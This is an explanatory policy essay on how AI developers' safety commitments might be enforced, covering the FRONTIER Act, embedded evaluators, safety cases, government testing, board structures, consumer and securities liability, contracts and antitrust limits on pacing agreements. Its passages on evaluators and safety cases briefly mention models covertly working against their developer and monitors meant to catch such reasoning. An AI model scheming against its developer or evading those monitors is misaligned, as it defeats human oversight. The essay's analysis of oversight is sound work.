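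Obernolte introduced the safety part of the proposal separately on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would be stricter than the state laws in several ways. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could no longer comply by promising very little. Large developers would need yearly compliance audits. Each day of a violation would count as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million instead of $1 million.

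The bill would protect less against the federal government. It has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity. A developer that supplied a model under national-security secrecy could postpone its public report if it sent the report to the Commerce Department. In the defence ministry example, the public might learn nothing until the developer released the model more widely.

State attorneys general could still sue under the bill if they opted in, but their case would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violation. An administration that wanted a release condition dropped could therefore bring a weak case and delay a stronger one from California. The state could resume its case only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the violation.

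In September the FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December. Like the defence bills, the FRONTIER Act expires unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027.

### Should developers need approval before a release?

Under a licensing law, a developer could not release a model until the government accepted its evidence, whereas all these measures let it release the model first and defend the decision afterwards. The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 comes close to licensing, since it would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. The bill faces the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

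The FRONTIER Act would take a middle course by requiring developers with the highest revenue and spending to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate. This goes beyond a compliance audit, since a developer could follow its framework perfectly and still fail. The organisation could not block a release, but it would have to notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

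The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A final order would have to state the factual basis for the decision and what would lead the secretary to lift it. That would be a real improvement on the private export-control letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline, which came with no published reasons. But under the bill, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, and the bill gives no method for weighing benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered epidemic.

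Critics of stricter rules worry mainly that a new company could struggle to pay for lawyers, auditors and months of testing, and that incumbents would gain if it stayed out of the market. Lawmakers have largely responded by exempting smaller developers. The outside assessments in the FRONTIER Act would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. For companies of that size, delaying a product costs more than the paperwork.

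Delay can also harm the public, as when the Fable 5 order took a strong model away from people defending computer networks. A rule that required approval for every update could even hold up a safety fix. Legislators could avoid much of this by reviewing only models with significantly greater abilities and giving the regulator a deadline. The EU code already relaxes some duties for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has assessed. But a regulator without enough staff to meet its deadline would have to approve models it had not understood or reject them without good reason.

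The shortage of experts is the most serious practical objection. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to let a "nascent industry of AI auditors" grow. The final law has no audit requirement. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking where the technology was going.

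They did not think the shortage was permanent. Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited specialists from leading developers by hiring quickly and paying more than usual government salaries. A legal requirement would also create steady demand for auditors, which voluntary testing does not. Illinois's start date of 2028 gives auditors some time to prepare, and is a reasonable compromise between waiting until 2030 and requiring audits now, when few people can perform them.

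A government that both licenses models and buys them has a conflict of interest that more staff would not solve. The commerce secretary and the defense secretary answer to the same president. If a developer refused to remove limits for the military, officials could delay approval of its next civilian model until it gave way. They could also approve an unsafe model because the military wanted it. The FRONTIER Act would increase this danger by giving the secretary the final decision on an emergency order. The secretary would have to consult the department's AI security official but could ignore the advice.

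Supporters of licensing can reply that the government already has this leverage. In June it stopped one model with an export rule and delayed another with a request. A law requiring published tests and written reasons would at least give developers something to enforce in court. That is a good argument for putting the power into a statute, but a weaker one for giving it to a cabinet secretary. An independent agency whose leaders the president could not easily dismiss would be harder to use as a bargaining tool, though the Supreme Court has grown more sceptical of such protections.

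State enforcement offers some of the same independence, because California's attorney general does not work for the president, who commands the military. The European Commission does not command an army either, though the EU's member states do. Federal pre-emption of state law would remove part of this independence in the United States. Congress could preserve it by letting state cases proceed alongside federal ones and requiring that any waiver for a military customer go to a body outside the executive branch, such as a court or a congressional committee.

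## What besides legislation could make the commitments hold?

Evaluators, directors, investors, customers and rivals can all deter a developer from breaking a safety commitment, even where no statute requires it. Most of these deterrents work best against a developer that breaks its commitment secretly. They work less well against one that changes the commitment openly, and least well against a government that wants a condition removed.

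### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei proposed in his essay of 12 September 2026 that organisations such as METR get ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems, training and safety practices. An evaluator with that access could read a red team's report when it arrived and see whether managers released the model anyway. The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access.

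Anthropic began giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access in mid-October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish.

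Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic could fix that by admitting more people, but giving METR a bank examiner's authority would be harder. An examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change course, while METR can only publish its findings.

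Anthropic also chose and will pay the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, some evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses. They have a good point, since a firm that hopes to sell Claude to its clients has a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic.

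*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

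None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. thezvi and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed all concluded that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. One of the researchers, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors haggling with the company over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and hopes to arrange a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027. That assessment would cover how test results inform release decisions, which would make it far more useful for checking release conditions.

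Embedded evaluators could also help competitors verify each other's restraint. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. With enough access, it could confirm to each company that the other had kept its condition, without revealing technical secrets. But it could not stop either company from rewriting its condition or withdrawing, since both joined voluntarily.

An evaluator would struggle to expose a government's demand. If an agency asked Anthropic to remove a filter, much of the evidence would probably be in customer data or lawyers' letters, which METR cannot see, or in classified documents. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which might at least alert a careful reader to a possible issue.

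### Safety cases

On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have a safety case before they continue frontier training. Google DeepMind already requires this kind of argument before general release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries.

The developer starts with a general claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this pattern. To argue that a model is not secretly working against its developer, OpenAI would have to support four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, the model has not attempted it in internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The structure shows how these claims depend on each other. For example, if monitors can't detect such reasoning, the absence of known attempts is only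 weak evidence that the model made none.

An if-then commitment lets a developer go ahead if poor tests miss a dangerous ability, while a developer that needs a safety case has to stop until it can argue that the model is safe. Requiring a safety case during training would also cover models that no customer has seen. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies mainly to externally deployed models, and only in some cases to internal ones.

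The weakness of a safety case is that someone has to decide whether its argument is good enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable. A developer in a close race could accept a weaker argument with each release without changing its written framework. Having an outsider judge the argument would make this harder, particularly if the developer had to publish the outsider's objections.

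A safety case would make the effect of a government's demand clear, though it would not give the developer any power to refuse. If the argument for releasing a model depends on its filters, an agency that wants the filters removed is asking for a model without a safety case. Officials would have to argue that other measures could replace the filters, or accept the risk knowingly.

### Testing agreements with governments

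In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A 2025 partnership extended the institute's reach by having a private company, Scale AI, run voluntary tests for developers. The company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* notes that developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute.

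Government testers bring expertise and access to secret intelligence about threats, but their agreements with developers do not let them block a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex even though the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak. A bad test result puts pressure on a developer only if it becomes public or leads officials to use some other power.

CAISI could hardly protect a release condition from the US government, because it is part of the Commerce Department and the administration has stopped it from publishing its assessments. The British institute doesn't answer to the US government, so its results could support an American developer that refused to hand over an unsafe model. But the institute depends on the developer for access and would probably never see a version built for the Pentagon.

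### What directors and trustees can block

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This lets them turn down profitable work without breaching their duty to shareholders. Anthropic warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

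The law allows directors to be cautious but does not require it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance shareholders' interests with the public's, so someone harmed by a reckless release could not sue on that basis. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the corporate form does not make directors accountable to the public. The company created the trust to address this.

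The trust elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or stop a release itself, but a board with a majority of trust-elected directors could do both. The trust has to act through directors it has already elected, who may disagree with it, and replacing them could take too long to affect a release decision.

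Anthropic's seven co-founders share 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's listing documents, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, the founders' special share lapses after a 450-day transition period. The trust would then matter much more. thezvi considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

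*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) identifies the Safety and Security Committee as the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that this committee could halt a release even if the model had met the company's risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. It is unclear whether the committee used this power in 2026.

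| Body | What it can block | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Board of a public benefit corporation | Any release or voluntary contract | It must weigh safety against profit but need not put safety first |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing directly; it can replace four of seven directors | The founders and employees can overrule it together |
| Anthropic's founders | Most shareholder proposals, and the election of directors the trust does not choose | Their special share lapses once most of them have left |
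| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The release of any model | Its members have to be willing to overrule the company's management |

These structures protect a developer from impatient investors, but competition also affects the people in charge. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). Its board also approved the policy that dropped the general promise to pause.

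The same insulation is more useful when a government threatens to switch suppliers. Public shareholders could not vote out Anthropic's leaders for losing the Pentagon as a customer, and the directors could justify the loss by citing the company's public purpose. But no trust or committee can lawfully ignore a valid order under the Defense Production Act.

### Liability for misleading the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. If a developer advertised that it never releases a model until outside attackers have failed to defeat its filters, and then secretly released one whose filters they had defeated, the FTC could argue that it had deceived its customers.

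A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency later subpoenaed both companies for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that officials want to compare what the companies promised with what they did. At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under consumer protection law that month.

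Consumer law is an imperfect way to enforce release conditions. Someone who pays for help with emails may not care how well the model's filters stop bioweapons research, and the people most at risk from a failure may not be customers. A settlement could still be valuable, because the FTC often resolves cases with an order that lasts 20 years and carries penalties for violations, and such an order could require a developer to follow its published framework.

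Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November also made it answerable to public investors. Buyers can sue the company over a false statement in the registration document if the statement was important to the value of the shares, and they do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 5% fall would erase about $55 billion. Investors would recover only part of such a loss, but even a small part would far exceed California's $1 million maximum penalty for one violation.

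Anthropic gave investors few promises to rely on. In nearly a hundred pages of risk factors, it warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to adopt adequate safeguards. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that progress could outrun the company's "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Anthropic also warned that it might discover some abilities only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If an investor later complained about a costly delay or a failed safeguard, Anthropic could reply that it had warned of both.

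Lawyers will therefore encourage a listed developer to promise less and warn more about risks. Securities law may still improve disclosure. Nine days before its listing, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its automated research threshold. Omitting important news at that point could have exposed it to lawsuits. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that OpenAI may list in 2027, which would give it a similar reason to be candid.

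Neither kind of liability does much to protect the commitments from government pressure. The FTC's chairman sits on the White House's AI task force, so the agency is unlikely to punish a developer for giving the administration what it wanted. State attorneys general and private investors are more independent, but they need evidence, and federal securities rules keep classified information out of public filings.

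### Contracts that keep a condition in force

A release condition normally stops applying once a customer has the model, but a contract can extend it. Suppose a developer cleared a model only because its misuse filters had withstood a red team. The contract could treat any version without those filters as a new model, which the developer would deliver only after it passed the same test. A customer that wanted the filters removed would then need the developer's agreement and new testing.

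Enforcement depends largely on where the model runs. A developer that hosts the model can keep the filters working and suspend the account of anyone who tries to bypass them. OpenAI kept this kind of control in its Pentagon agreement, while Anthropic had only its contract. Hardware that loads a model only if the developer has digitally signed that version could be a compromise. The customer could run the model privately, but would need the developer's approval to run a retrained copy. A state with physical possession of the machines and enough time might still get around the signature check.

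The government can reasonably ask for assurances in return. A commander who depends on a model could require long notice before any withdrawal, the right to test each update, and guaranteed service during an ongoing operation. A neutral party could also hold a backup copy in case the developer went bankrupt. The backup would have to be the approved version, including its filters, or it would be an easy way around the condition.

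Contracts could help commitments hold under competition because a developer can change its own policy alone but needs the other party's consent to change a contract. If hundreds of hospitals and banks had bought Claude on the condition that Anthropic followed its framework, dropping a safeguard could breach all of those contracts. But many customers would waive a safety clause to get a better model sooner. Insurers could demand similar terms, as they do when they require sprinklers in warehouses, though Anthropic has warned that a catastrophic incident could cause damages too large to insure.

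Other contracts give a developer a financial reason to release. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The payments due within 12 months slightly exceed a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate ($16.96 billion × 4 = $67.8 billion). Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford a delay of several months. During a longer delay, it would be paying for many chips it wasn't using.

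A contract can bind the government only as long as the government is willing to act as a customer. The government can buy elsewhere or, if courts follow the D.C. Circuit, perhaps exclude the supplier because of the filters. A developer is in a much stronger position if it negotiates such terms before the Pentagon relies on its model than if it asks for them during a war.

### The White House Accord

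On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, assign an internal team to check those controls, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The one-page agreement is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

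The Accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for auditors to assess whether controls are "operating as intended". It does not set a threshold or require anyone to withhold a model. It also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A developer could therefore weaken its release conditions and still comply with the Accord, as long as the weaker controls worked as it intended.

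The Accord may have more legal effect than Trump's description of it as "morally binding" suggests, because a company that advertises these commitments and then ignores them risks a deception claim. But only the companies made commitments, and the president did not promise not to interfere with their safeguards.

### Can competitors agree to wait?

Joint restraint addresses competition more directly than any other voluntary tool. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a letter that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global slowdown of automated AI research. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest US developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. thezvi reads Anthropic's listing documents as confirming that the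 company would not slow down alone. A month later, however, Anthropic paused some releases by itself.

Six days after the endorsements, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that an agreement to slow down would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. To win, they would have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, and executives publicly praising the same essay is weak evidence of that.

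A real pacing agreement would risk violating the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see such an agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Safety may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

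If developers agreed that none of them would release a new model before June, they would be directly fixing the pace of competition. If they adopted a common test for misuse filters and each decided independently when its model had passed, they would be closer to ordinary industry standard-setting, which courts generally treat more leniently. A common test would also be better for safety, since it would hold back models with bad filters until the filters improved, without delaying models with good ones.

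Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem in his essay and wanted the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. AI companies nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. The administration's term "moat-digging" implied that the largest developers wanted protection from smaller rivals. That suspicion is reasonable if the largest developers write the rules alone, but they could address it by letting any developer join and having outsiders set the test.

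Even a lawful agreement would not bind Chinese developers, and Chinese state media dismissed the proposal as a club that excluded China. The agreement would also depend on the goodwill of the US government, which could grant an exemption and then threaten to withdraw it unless the members let the military have models that had not passed the common test.
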